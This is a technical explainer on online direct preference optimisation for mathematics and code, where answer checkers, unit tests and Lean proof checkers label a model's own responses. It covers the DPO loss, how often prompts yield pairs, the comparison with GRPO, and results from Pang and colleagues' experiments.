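# Online DPO for mathematics and code with preference labels from answer checkers, unit tests and proof checkers

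## How a checker turns a model's own answers into preference pairs

Online direct preference optimisation (online DPO) trains a language model on pairs of its own recent responses to the same prompt. A label marks one response in each pair as better, and training raises its probability relative to the other. These labels usually come from people or other language models. When a mathematics problem has a known answer or a programming task comes with tests, an ordinary program can check the responses instead, and a response it accepts is labelled better than one it rejects.

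The policy, a term from reinforcement learning, is the model being trained. For each prompt, it is a probability distribution over possible responses, and training changes that distribution. A verifier is a program that decides whether a response is correct, and a verifier label is a preference that follows from its verdicts. A judge label comes from a language model asked to compare or score responses, and a reward-model label comes from a model that only outputs a quality score. Judges and reward models estimate how good a response is, whereas a verifier applies a fixed rule to a much narrower question.

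The whole procedure is a loop.

1. Take a batch of prompts, each with an answer key, a set of tests or a formal statement to prove.
2. Sample N responses to each prompt from the policy, with enough randomness that they differ.
3. Run the verifier on every response.
4. For each prompt, draw one accepted response (the chosen response) and one that failed (the rejected response). If all N passed or all N failed, skip the prompt.
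5. Update the policy with the DPO loss on these pairs.
6. Refresh the model that generates the responses, so that it has the policy's new weights, and start again.

Once the prompts and their keys exist, no person needs to read anything.

### Where the idea came from

Researchers were training models on their own correct solutions before DPO existed. In *STaR*, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) had a 6-billion-parameter model write out reasoning and an answer for each training question. They kept the attempts whose answer matched the key, fine-tuned the original model on those, and repeated the process. They did not train on the wrong attempts, so the model learned nothing from problems it failed and stopped improving once it solved no new ones. To address this, they showed the model the correct answer as a hint and let it produce reasoning that led there.

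*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced DPO, which learns from the bad response as well as the good one. It used fixed datasets in which people had compared two responses, for tasks such as summarisation and dialogue. Early in 2024, *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) took DPO online by having the policy produce new responses during training. Another language model picked the better response, so the labels were judge labels.

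In *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024) sampled 30 solutions to each of the about 7,500 training problems in GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. They compared each final answer with the key and built up to 10 pairs per problem, each pairing a right solution with a wrong one, for a total of 55,000 to 60,000 pairs per round. After four rounds of training with an extra term in the loss, accuracy on the test problems had risen from 55.6% to 81.6%.

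### The DPO loss

DPO starts from a standard aim in reinforcement learning from human feedback: find the policy with the highest expected reward $r(x,y)$, where $x$ is the prompt and $y$ the response, minus a penalty for drifting away from a frozen copy of the policy. The frozen copy is the reference model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and a number $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The solution has a known form:

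$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}{Z(x)}$$

Here $Z(x)$ is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. It is a sum over every possible response, which makes it hopelessly expensive to compute. Rafailov and colleagues solved the equation for the reward instead, which gives $r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$. Two responses to the same prompt share the same $Z(x)$, so it cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. And the difference is all that the Bradley-Terry model needs. This is an old statistical model of paired comparisons, in which the probability that one response beats another depends only on the gap between their rewards. Fitting the policy to the labels under that model gives the loss for one pair:

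$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r \mid x)}\right)$$

In this formula, $y_c$ is the chosen response and $y_r$ is the rejected one. $\pi_\theta$ is the policy with weights $\theta$, and $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability it gives to the whole response $y$ after the prompt $x$, which is the product of the token probabilities. The logarithms are natural, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The quantity inside the large brackets is the margin. It equals $\beta$ times the difference between the change in the chosen response's log-probability from its starting value and the same change for the rejected response. Training averages the loss over many pairs.

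If a policy produces 8 responses to a problem and the verifier accepts 3, pairing each accepted response with each of the 5 rejected ones gives 15 possible pairs. In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) drew one pair at random per prompt and also tried a variant that averages the loss over all the pairs. At the start, the policy and the reference model are identical, so both ratios are 1, the margin is 0 and the loss is $\log 2$, or 0.693. Suppose updates then raise the log-probability of the chosen response by 4 and lower that of the rejected one by 6. With $\beta = 0.1$, the value that both Pang's and Lanchantin's groups used in mathematics, the margin becomes $0.1 \times (4 + 6) = 1.0$ and the loss falls to 0.313.

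A rise of 4 in log-probability makes a response about 55 times as likely, but the change per token can be small. In a 300-token solution, each token's log-probability rises by only about 0.013 on average.

The loss would be the same if the chosen response had *fallen* by 2 and the rejected one by 12, because the formula uses only the difference. Training can therefore lower the loss without making correct solutions more likely in absolute terms.

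The gradient, which sets the direction of each weight update, has one term that raises the probability of the chosen response and another that lowers the probability of the rejected one. Both terms are scaled by $\beta$ times $\sigma$ of the negative margin. In the example, the $\sigma$ factor starts at 0.5 and falls to 0.27 when the margin reaches 1.0, so pairs that the policy already orders correctly by a wide margin count for less. This holds as long as the reference model stays fixed. If a new copy of the policy replaces the reference model before every update, the margin is zero whenever the loss is computed, so the factor stays at 0.5 and all pairs are scaled equally.

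### What a verifier accepts, and what it leaves unchecked

For mathematics, the usual verifier is an answer checker. The one in *When Right Meets Wrong* (2026), a paper on a different training method, assigns 1 if the answer extracted from the response equals the key and 0 otherwise. All the paper's training problems have integer answers, so equality is easy to test. It is harder to test when the same answer can be written in several ways. For example, 2/4, 1/2 and 0.5 are the same number, but a checker that compares characters will accept only the one written the same way as the key. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls plain comparison of answers "simple but brittle" for this reason.

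Math-Verify, an open-source checker that Lanchantin and colleagues used, compares answers algebraically. According to the copy of its documentation on the software index Ecosyste.ms, it extracts the answer from the text, converts it into an expression in SymPy (a Python library for symbolic mathematics), and compares that expression with the answer key. PyTorch, a machine-learning library, has its own answer checker. According to its documentation, this checker tests for symbolic equivalence if Math-Verify is installed and otherwise only strips the spaces and compares strings, so the same response can be labeled differently depending on whether Math-Verify is installed.

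An answer checker checks only the final answer. Pang and colleagues explicitly assume a measure of correctness for that answer but not for the steps before it. A lucky guess, or a derivation with two errors that cancel out, therefore gets the same label as a sound derivation. The risk is greatest with multiple choice, where a guess among four options is right a quarter of the time. Lanchantin and colleagues removed multiple-choice questions from their training data because such questions reward a model for naming an option without useful reasoning. They also removed problems that ask for a proof, since these have no final answer to match.

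Some developers use a language model to check responses against reference answers. For science and engineering questions, *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), a report on the model of that name, describes a grader that is another language model, prompted with the problem, the response and a reference answer. The report classes this as a verifiable reward. The grader has an answer key, as a verifier does, but its verdict depends on how a model reads the text, so its labels have more in common with a judge's than the term "verifiable" suggests.

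For code, the verifier is a test runner. It runs the program in a sandbox, an environment cut off from the rest of the machine, feeds it inputs and compares the outputs with the expected ones. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026), an overview of training methods, reports that the developers of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, used test cases from the programming-exercise site LeetCode. Many such tasks are available, and *Learning from Failures* (2026) draws on about 370,000 items, mainly in Python, that a sandbox can check.

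Passing the tests is evidence only about the tested inputs. A sorting function that drops repeated values will pass every test in which no value repeats. Tests also don't measure whether a program is readable, and they don't catch a slow program without a time limit. Scores can be graded instead of pass or fail, and *Step 3.5 Flash* reports a "soft" reward for code. Since DPO needs only an ordering, a graded score could pair a program that passes nine tests out of ten with one that passes four, which would make the chosen response a wrong program.

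A proof checker is the strictest of the three verifiers. In Lean, a language for formal mathematics, both the theorem and its proof are code, and the checker accepts a proof only if every inference follows from the rules. Zelikman and colleagues noted in 2022 that earlier work on learning to prove theorems had relied on being able to test a proof directly, and that many domains have no comparable test. *Sequent-Prover* (2026) applies DPO outside Lean, to reasoning in the format of SMT solvers, which determine whether a set of logical and arithmetical constraints can all hold at once.

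Lean cannot check whether a formal statement means what its author intended. Subtraction on Lean's natural numbers never goes below zero, so 3 − 5 is 0, and a theorem about differences may be true in Lean for a reason unrelated to the original problem. If a theorem's hypotheses contradict each other, any conclusion follows from them. In both cases the proof is valid and Lean accepts it.

An incorrect response that a verifier accepts is a false positive, and a correct response that it rejects is a false negative. In DPO, a false positive may become the chosen response, so that training promotes a mistake. A false negative may become the rejected response, and training lowers the probability of a correct solution because of, for example, how a fraction was written.

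### Prompts that yield no pair

A pair needs a success and a failure on the same prompt. Let $p$ be the probability that one sampled response to that prompt passes the verifier. If the verifier makes no mistakes, $p$ is what researchers call pass@1. All $N$ responses pass with probability $p^N$ and all fail with probability $(1-p)^N$, so the chance that the prompt gives at least one pair is

$$1 - p^N - (1-p)^N$$

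| Chance of passing, $p$ | N = 8 | N = 30 | N = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.99 | over 0.99 | over 0.99 |
| 0.1 | 0.57 | 0.96 | over 0.99 |
| 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.26 | 0.47 |
| 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.06 |

The formula is symmetrical, so a problem that the policy gets right 99% of the time is as unlikely to yield a pair as one that it gets right 1% of the time. Researchers have used the sample sizes in the table. *Learning from Failures* generated 8 responses per question, Pang's group generated 30 on GSM8K, and *DeepSeekMath* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) sampled 64. More samples help a lot at $p = 0.1$ but little at $p = 0.001$, where even 64 attempts leave about 94% of prompts without a pair.

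The table applies to a model's success rate on a single prompt, not its average accuracy over a collection. A policy that scores 50% on a collection may nearly always solve half of the problems and almost never solve the other half, in which case hardly any prompt gives a pair. Real collections seem to lie between this extreme and one where the policy solves every problem half the time. Lanchantin and colleagues report that their training on NuminaMath, a large set of mathematics problems with answers, skipped roughly half of the prompts in each batch.

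The number of pairs also changes as the policy improves. In Pang's experiment on ARC, a set of multiple-choice science questions, it fell from about 20,000 in the first round to 11,000 in the second and 5,000 in the third, because more and more questions had no wrong response to use. Pang and colleagues made the sampling more random in later rounds, hoping to get more errors. On GSM8K, they addressed the opposite problem, questions with no correct response, by adding the human-written solution from the dataset to the accepted responses. This keeps hard problems in the training data, but the policy did not write the chosen responses for them.

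DPO with a pass/fail verifier gets no preference pairs from prompts that the policy always solves or always fails. Fine-tuning on correct solutions, as in STaR, also gets nothing from the prompts it always fails, but can still learn from those it always solves. For DPO to use two correct responses as a pair, something other than the verifier has to rank them. *Self-Improvement with Auxiliary Rewards* (2026) tests this on past problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. It uses the verifier only to select correct responses, then ranks pairs of them by scores such as the model's own confidence, with random ranking as a control.

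### From offline to online

Step 6 of the loop, refreshing the model that generates responses, can happen often or never. Lanchantin and colleagues describe the frequency with $s$, the number of policy updates between refreshes. In offline DPO, the original setting, $s$ is infinite because the starting model generates all the responses once and is never refreshed. Iterative DPO refreshes the model after each round, which is typically a full pass over the data; in Pang's experiments a round could last up to 5,000 updates. Semi-online DPO refreshes it every few updates, with $s$ between 5 and 100 in Lanchantin's runs. Online DPO has $s = 1$, so every pair comes from the current policy.

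Other writers define online DPO differently. A survey by Winata, Zhao and colleagues (2024), *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks*, classes iterative DPO as online DPO, so a claim about "online DPO" may concern a method that generates a new set of responses only three or four times in total.

A small $s$ helps keep responses from going stale. After a few thousand updates, the policy may no longer make the errors in its old rejected responses, and it may make new ones that no pair contains. A larger $s$ allows faster generation because the generating model can answer all the prompts in an interval in parallel, without waiting for new weights. Refreshing the reference model is a separate decision. In their mathematics runs, Lanchantin et al. updated it together with the generating model for semi-online and online DPO, and kept it fixed for offline DPO.

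PPO (proximal policy optimisation) and GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) can use the same verifier without forming pairs. PPO samples responses from the current policy, or one very close to it, and treats the verdict as a reward to maximise. It also trains a value model to predict the reward, and reinforces whatever does better than predicted. Shao and colleagues introduced GRPO to avoid training a value model. GRPO samples a group of responses to each prompt and compares each one with the group's average, so it learns from all 8 responses in the earlier example, while DPO with a single pair uses 2. If all 8 pass or all 8 fail, each response equals the average, and the verdicts provide no training signal for GRPO either.

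## What theory says DPO learns from correctness labels

DPO, PPO and GRPO can all start from the same verdicts and, in theory, the same objective, which is to maximize expected reward minus β times the policy's drift from the reference model. The usual measure of drift is the KL divergence, which averages $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the policy's own responses. With a pass/fail reward, this objective has a solution that can be written in one line, but DPO's loss, trained on verifier labels, has a different solution.

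### The optimum under a pass/fail reward

Let the reward be 1 for a correct response and 0 for an incorrect one, and suppose that the verifier makes no mistakes. The general solution multiplies each response's reference probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and then rescales. Here the factor is $e^{1/\beta}$ for every correct response and 1 for every incorrect one. If the reference model solves the problem with probability $p$, the optimal policy solves it with probability

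$$p^* = \frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta} + 1 - p}$$

For $p = 0.3$ and $\beta = 1$, the numerator is $0.3 \times 2.718 = 0.815$, and $p^*$ is $0.815/1.515$, or about 0.54. Each correct response becomes 1.79 times as likely, and each incorrect one 0.66 times as likely. Two correct solutions keep their relative frequencies, so this optimum does not shift probability toward the shorter or more elegant one.

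The odds of success rise by a factor of $e^{1/\beta}$, which is about 22,000 at $\beta = 0.1$. A prompt that the reference model solves 30% of the time would then be solved 99.99% of the time, and one that it solves once in a thousand attempts would reach 96%. If the reference model has no chance of solving a prompt, the success rate stays at zero for any $\beta$.

### Why DPO does not stop there

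At this optimum, the DPO margin between any correct response and any incorrect one is exactly 1, the difference between their rewards. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a margin of 1 means that the correct response wins a comparison with probability $\sigma(1)$, or about 0.73. The incorrect response sometimes wins because the model assumes noisy choices. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* derives the model by assuming that a person perceives each option's reward plus a random error and picks the option with the larger sum. This reasonably describes someone comparing two summaries, but an answer checker has no random error of this kind, so the correct response wins every time.

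Suppose the better response wins a fraction $q$ of comparisons. The average DPO loss at margin $m$ is then $-q\log\sigma(m) - (1-q)\log\sigma(-m)$, which is smallest where $\sigma(m) = q$. For $q = 0.73$, the best margin is about 1. For $q = 1$, there is no best margin because the loss keeps falling as the margin grows and never reaches zero. It is 0.313 at a margin of 1, 0.0067 at 5 and 0.00005 at 10. If the optimum of the KL objective is at a margin of 1, a trainer would have to reverse about 27% of the verifier's labels at random to make DPO stop there.

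Rafailov and colleagues describe their loss as a simple cross-entropy, the loss used in logistic regression. The weights in logistic regression also grow without limit when a line separates the two classes perfectly. *Can DPO Learn Diverse Human Values?* (2024) interprets the DPO loss as a smooth substitute for one that only counts wrongly ordered pairs. That simpler loss would be zero at any positive margin, while the DPO loss keeps falling as the margin grows.

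Azar and colleagues raised this objection in 2023, in the paper that introduced identity preference optimisation (IPO). If one response always wins, the fitted reward gap must be infinite, and the penalty for drift cannot restrain the policy however large β is. *An Overview and Discussion on Using Large Language Models for Implementation Generation* (2025) attributes the overfitting to a nonlinear transformation of the preference probabilities, which IPO replaces with the identity. DPO's transformation is the log-odds, which is about 1 for a probability of 0.73 and infinite for a probability of 1. IPO's loss is the squared distance between a fixed target of $1/(2\beta)$ and the gap between the two responses' log-probability changes. At $\beta = 0.1$ the target is 5, and the loss pushes the gap back down if it exceeds 5.

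*How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) proves that DPO has a unique optimum when the sampling covers every response, though unlike IPO's, it generally has no closed form. The proof uses preference probabilities for pairs in general, but a pass/fail verifier gives no preference between two correct responses. If the training loop skips such pairs, the optimum is no longer unique. A policy that never produces an incorrect response can then bring the loss to zero while dividing its probability among the correct ones in almost any way. The optimum of the KL-regularized objective keeps the correct responses in the same proportions as the reference policy, but nothing in this loss preserves those proportions.

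In practice, margins stay far from infinite. The factor that scales a pair's gradient falls from 0.5 at a margin of 0 to 0.0067 at a margin of 5, where the pair has almost no further effect. An online run may also use each pair only once, and fewer prompts yield pairs as the policy improves. How much these effects limit the margins depends on the learning rate, the number of updates and the difficulty of the problems. β still affects the size of each step, but it no longer determines which policy training converges to.

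Refreshing the reference model weakens the first brake, because it resets the margin to zero. Even the optimum of the KL objective then moves every round, since each new round multiplies the odds of a correct answer by $e^{1/\beta}$ again. At $\beta = 1$, a success rate of 0.30 would rise to 0.54, 0.76, 0.90 and 0.96 over four rounds.

### When the chosen response becomes less likely

In the earlier example, log-probability changes of −2 for the chosen response and −12 for the rejected one gave the same loss as changes of +4 and −6. With the first pair, the chosen response falls to about a seventh of its original probability, even though its probability relative to the rejected response rises. This is called likelihood displacement.

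Probabilities sum to one, so any probability the pair loses goes to other responses. Suppose a problem has a single correct response, and the policy gives 20% to that response, 20% to the rejected response and 60% to other wrong answers. If training changes the log-probabilities of the correct and rejected responses by −2 and −12, the correct response falls to 2.7% and the other wrong answers rise to 97.3%. At $\beta = 0.1$, the loss more than halves, from 0.693 to 0.313, even though the policy now rarely solves the problem.

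*Towards Analyzing and Understanding the Limitations of DPO* (2024) gives an early explanation that is only partly convincing. It analyses the gradient of the loss with respect to the probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses, and concludes that DPO lowers the rejected probability faster than it raises the chosen one. The derivative has size $\beta\sigma(-m)/\pi_\theta(y_c \mid x)$ for the chosen response and $\beta\sigma(-m)/\pi_\theta(y_r \mid x)$ for the rejected one, so the loss is more sensitive to the less likely response, which during training tends to be the rejected one. But a network does not adjust the two probabilities independently, and the gradients with respect to their log-probabilities are equal in size. The analysis, which the paper left for later experiments to validate, can account for a slow rise in the chosen response's probability but not for a fall.

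DPO can lower the probability of the preferred response only if the two responses interact through the weights they share. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin et al., 2024) traces this displacement to pairs whose responses have similar internal representations in the model. In its simplest example, training a model to prefer "No" to "Never" can sharply raise the probability of "Yes". The update moves the model's internal state along the difference between the representations of the two words. When these are similar, most of what they share cancels, and a third word may match the remainder better than either of them.

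Verifier pairs seem likely to cause this fall in the chosen response's likelihood. A right and a wrong solution to the same problem may be identical until one arithmetic error, and the upward and downward gradients cancel exactly on the shared opening. After the error, the two solutions still share many tokens in almost the same context, and DPO pushes these tokens up in the right solution and down in the wrong one. An added likelihood term, like the one in Pang's loss, counters the fall by directly raising the likelihood of the chosen response.

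*Simultaneous Reward Distillation and Preference Learning* (2024) concludes that, on offline datasets with noisy labels, DPO's optimal policy can give very high probability to tokens that never appear in a preferred response. Online sampling should make this harder to sustain because, unlike a fixed offline dataset, it draws new responses from the current policy. A wrong answer that becomes common will soon be sampled, fail the verifier and become a rejected response.

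### Why GRPO's first update points the same way

GRPO converts each verdict into an advantage, which is the response's reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. If a fraction $\hat p$ of the group passes, the mean is $\hat p$ and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)}$. Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, works out the two possible values:

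$$A_{\text{correct}} = \sqrt{\frac{1-\hat p}{\hat p}} \qquad A_{\text{incorrect}} = -\sqrt{\frac{\hat p}{1-\hat p}}$$

With 3 correct responses out of 8, these are 1.29 and −0.77. With only 1 correct, they are 2.65 and −0.38, so a rare success gets a strong push and each of the common failures gets a weak one. On easy prompts, where most responses are correct, a rare failure gets the strong push and each success gets a weak one.

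The two sides always balance in total. In the first example, $3 \times 1.29$ and $5 \times 0.77$ both come to 3.87. Now let $g_c$ be the gradient of the log-probability averaged over the correct responses in the group, and $g_i$ the same average over the incorrect ones. Before the policy has moved, GRPO's update for the prompt is

$$\frac{1}{8}\,(3.87\,g_c - 3.87\,g_i) = 0.48\,(g_c - g_i)$$

and in general $\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)}\,(g_c - g_i)$.

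For DPO, when the policy and the reference model are identical, the logistic factor is 0.5, and a pair drawn at random from the same group gives, on average, $\frac{\beta}{2}(g_c - g_i)$, which has the same direction. Truong, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning*, prove this pairwise form for groups with at least one success and one failure, assuming pass/fail rewards and no clipping. *When Right Meets Wrong* derives it by rewriting GRPO's objective as a sum over all pairs of one correct and one incorrect response in the group.

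*AMIR-GRPO* (Yari and Koto, 2026) argues that a group of $G$ responses contains on the order of $G^2$ comparisons, which GRPO collapses into $G$ numbers. With pass/fail rewards, this loses nothing in the first update. Averaging all 15 pair differences in the example gives $g_c - g_i$ again, because the 15 pairs contain only 8 different responses. Using all the pairs does reduce noise. If individual gradients vary equally among correct and incorrect responses, one random pair has 3.75 times the variance of the full average.

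The methods differ in how they weight each prompt. GRPO gives a prompt with 1 success in 8 a weight of 0.33 and a prompt with 4 successes in 8 a weight of 0.5. DPO weights both prompts equally, whether it uses one pair per prompt or averages the loss over all pairs.

The same direction also appears in the gradient of the success probability itself. Averaged over the policy's own responses, the gradient of the log-probability is zero, and from this it follows that

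$$\nabla p = p(1-p)\,(\bar g_c - \bar g_i)$$

where the bars mark exact averages over all correct and all incorrect responses. Three methods therefore share a direction on any single prompt and disagree about how much the prompt should count. The table gives the average weight when a prompt without both a success and a failure counts as zero for GRPO and DPO. Each column is scaled so that a prompt with $p = 0.5$ has weight 1.

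| Chance of passing, $p$ | Gradient of $p$ itself | GRPO, 8 responses | DPO, one pair from 8 responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.36 | 0.45 | 0.57 |
| 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.08 |

DPO treats mixed prompts equally, which favours hard problems somewhat. The effect is much smaller than "equally" suggests, because hard problems seldom produce a mixed group. The weights are the same for $p = 0.9$ and $p = 0.99$.

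This calculation also makes displacement less of a concern. Since the average first update of online DPO points along $\nabla p$, a small enough gradient step on a single prompt raises the chance of success. If the correct response in the pair becomes less likely, other correct responses must gain more probability than it loses. Offline DPO has no such guarantee once its stored responses are no longer typical of the policy.

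### Where the two methods part

GRPO and DPO can differ from the first update, because standard GRPO divides each response's contribution by its length in tokens, whereas DPO uses the log-probability of the whole response. Yari and Koto note that GRPO's division favours short correct answers and weakens the penalty on long wrong ones. *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model* (2025) assumes a newer variant that divides by the group's total token count, which preserves the direction $g_c - g_i$ within a prompt.

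With a fixed reference model, DPO's logistic factor for a pair after the first update depends on how far the policy has moved from that model. A pair with a margin of 3 has a factor of 0.05, and a pair that the policy orders wrongly, with a margin of −1, has a factor of 0.73. GRPO's advantages depend only on the current success rate, not on how far the policy has moved from its starting point. If DPO's reference model moves with every update, as in Lanchantin's online runs, DPO also stops tracking that distance, and every pair keeps a factor of 0.5.

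GRPO can also anchor the policy to a reference model, but through a separate KL penalty, and this gives it a different destination. Mroueh studies what happens when each round solves the penalised problem exactly, starting from a reference model that stays fixed. Leaving out a small constant that prevents division by zero, his recursion is

$$\log\frac{p_n}{1-p_n} = \log\frac{p_{\text{ref}}}{1-p_{\text{ref}}} + \frac{1}{\beta\sqrt{p_{n-1}(1-p_{n-1})}}$$

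With $\beta = 2$, GRPO's recursion takes the success rate from 0.3 to 0.56, and the rate then settles at 0.54. The plain KL objective needed $\beta = 1$ to reach the same rate, because GRPO divides the reward by its standard deviation, which is close to 0.5 there, and this roughly doubles the reward. With $\beta = 1$, GRPO's success rate goes to 0.79, 0.83 and 0.86 and keeps climbing until it is just short of 1. So GRPO can also bring the success rate close to 1, though a large enough $\beta$ stops it partway. With a perfect verifier and a fixed reference model, DPO's loss has no such stopping point at any $\beta$.

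Clipping matters when GRPO makes several updates on one batch. It uses the ratio of a response's probability under the current policy to its probability under the policy that generated it. GRPO stops reinforcing a correct response once this ratio exceeds $1+\varepsilon$, and stops pushing down an incorrect one once it falls below $1-\varepsilon$. DPO has no cut-off, but its updates shrink gradually. The pairwise formulas in *When Right Meets Wrong* apply the limit to whole responses, while the usual implementation applies it to each token. In the earlier 300-token solution that became 55 times as likely, each token became only about 1.3% more likely, so a limit of, say, 20% would affect the solution if applied to the whole response but not if applied to each token. With a single update per batch, the ratio is exactly 1 and clipping has no effect, which is why *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward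 Model* can leave it out of its analysis.

### Is GRPO secretly DPO?

The slogan "Your GRPO Is Secretly DPO" is the subtitle of *It Takes Two* (2025), which tested GRPO with groups of two responses. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (Roitman, 2026), groups of two matched groups of 16 but were weak on prompts with low pass rates.

The algebra makes the first result less surprising. In a group of two, GRPO gets no signal if both responses are correct or both are incorrect. If one is correct and the other is not, their advantages are +1 and −1, so they form a preference pair. At pass rate $p$, such a mixed pair occurs with probability $2p(1-p)$, and the average update is proportional to $\nabla p$. DPO with two samples per prompt and a freshly updated reference model has the same average update, up to a constant. The algebra is also consistent with the weakness at low pass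 rates. At $p = 0.01$, a group of two is mixed 2% of the time and a group of 16 about 15% of the time, although the larger group requires eight times as many responses.

Truong and colleagues' theorem does not fully support their claim that DPO keeps GRPO's optimisation direction while avoiding repeated on-policy sampling. It shows that both methods add up the same pair differences with positive weights, but if the weights differ, the sums can point in different directions, particularly when improving on one prompt makes another worse. The theorem's groups also come from the current policy, so it does not justify ending on-policy sampling. In their experiments, plain DPO on whole trajectories scored 30.0% on AIME 2024, compared with 40.0% for a GRPO variant. This is not a clean test of the theory, because a language model judged correctness and their pairing also rewarded short trajectories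 with few tool calls.

Yari and Koto's experiment also counts against treating the two losses as interchangeable. They added a DPO-style loss to GRPO and trained on GSM8K. A redundant loss should have changed little. Accuracy barely moved on GSM8K itself but rose on all six other mathematics benchmarks, for example from 45.0% to 47.8% on AMC 2023 with a 7-billion-parameter model. However, their reward also scored format and calibrated confidence, so the added pairs could rank one correct answer above another. The gain may come from that extra information rather than from the form of the loss.

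In their survey *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*, Shen, Luo and colleagues (2026) place DPO outside the GRPO family. They describe it as a classification problem that needs no fresh responses, and argue that it therefore gives up on-policy exploration, which they consider the reason GRPO works on verifiable tasks. This criticism is fair for DPO on a fixed dataset but does not apply to online DPO, which samples new responses at every update and can reinforce a solution method the model found minutes earlier. Iterative DPO falls in between, since its responses may be thousands of updates old. GRPO does not explore in any stronger sense than online DPO, because both find new solutions only through randomness in sampling.

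Shen and colleagues also warn that comparing benchmark scores across this divide can mislead, because the gradients optimise different objectives. This warning partly applies to online DPO. With a freshly updated reference model, online DPO does increase the success probability on each prompt. If the reference model is fixed, the logistic weights depend on each response's history as well as its correctness, so the gradient no longer matches that of expected reward.

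### What the proofs assume

Most of these results are for a single prompt and a policy that can take any distribution over responses to it, whereas a real network uses the same weights for every prompt. In the formulas, a higher $p$ can only raise a prompt's pass@k, which is $1-(1-p)^k$. If pass@k falls on some problem after training, the cause must be something the formulas leave out, such as interference from other prompts or sampling noise. Mroueh relaxes the assumption of exact optimisation and shows that the success rate stays near its predicted limit if the errors in each round are small, which has to be tested experimentally for a particular model.

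The proofs also count every response that passes the verifier as correct, including false positives. At the optimum, a false positive's probability relative to any response that fails the verifier is therefore higher by the same factor of $e^{1/\beta}$.

Ranking a pair correctly in DPO also doesn't guarantee that the model will generate the right answer. *Can DPO Learn Diverse Human Values?* studies how often a trained model orders unseen pairs correctly, and it counts a pair as correct when the margin is positive. But the margin measures change relative to the reference model. Suppose the reference model is 10,000 times as likely to give the wrong answer as the right one, and training narrows the gap in log-probability by 5. The margin is positive, so the pair counts as correct, but the policy is still about 67 times as likely to give the wrong answer.

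## Training experiments in mathematics

The main early experiment with verifier labels in mathematics is Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization, which Pang and colleagues published in April 2024. It used iterative DPO to train Llama-2-70B-Chat, which much smaller models have since overtaken. The group trained it separately on GSM8K, ARC and MATH. The 12,500 competition problems in MATH are much harder than those in GSM8K.

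| Accuracy on test questions (%) | GSM8K | ARC | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 55.6 | 77.8 | 12.5 |
| Fine-tuning on the chosen responses only | 65.2 | 79.8 | 16.8 |
| Plain DPO | 61.8 | 82.8 | 12.4 |
| Full method, round 1 | 73.1 | 84.8 | 17.7 |
| Full method, round 2 | 78.0 | 86.2 | 19.9 |
| Full method, round 3 | 81.1 | 86.7 | 20.8 |
| Full method, round 4 | 81.6 | not run | not run |

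On GSM8K, fine-tuning and plain DPO used only the first round's data, so it is fair to compare them with the full method after round 1. Fine-tuning on the correct solutions alone, much as STaR does, reached 65.2%, about 8 points less than the full method reached with the same samples. Pang and colleagues suggest that the rejected responses account for the difference. When they fine-tuned on correct solutions only, the probability of the wrong ones also rose and stayed only slightly lower.

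A second round adds new pairs as well as a newer policy, so the gain could come from the extra data alone. To test this, the group doubled the number of pairs in a single round and got 74.8%, compared with 78.0% for two ordinary rounds. The doubled run may have been at a slight disadvantage. The usual limit of 5,000 updates, at 16 pairs per update, covers 80,000 pairs, so if that limit applied, the run could not have trained on all of its roughly 110,000 to 120,000 pairs.

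On GSM8K, training must have changed which answer was the most common on many problems, not just made the model give its existing most common answer more reliably. A single response from the trained model scored 81.6%, while a majority vote over 32 responses from the starting model, which approximates that model's most common answer, scored 70.7%. On MATH the gap was smaller, with 20.8% for the trained model's single response and 18.8% for the starting model's vote.

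These baselines are all simpler ways of using the same model and data. Pang and colleagues did not run PPO, so their results cannot show whether DPO outperforms reinforcement learning. That comparison requires runs of both methods under the same reward, such as those in the 2025 projects DPO-VP and Online-DPO-R1.

### The added likelihood term

The full method differs from plain DPO by one term in the loss:

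$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} - \alpha\,\frac{\log \pi_\theta(y_c \mid x)}{|y_c|}$$

Here $|y_c|$ is the length of the chosen response in tokens, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the term. The group tried four values of $\alpha$ from 0.25 to 2 and settled on 1. Minimising the new term makes the chosen response more likely.

On GSM8K, adding the term to DPO raised first-round accuracy by 11 points. On MATH, plain DPO did not improve the starting model, and applying it after fine-tuning the model on the chosen responses lowered accuracy from 16.8% to 10.5%. Likelihood displacement probably caused plain DPO's weaker results, because on GSM8K the chosen responses became less likely during plain DPO and more likely with the added term. On ARC, where their probability barely changed under plain DPO, leaving out the term lowered accuracy by only 2 points.

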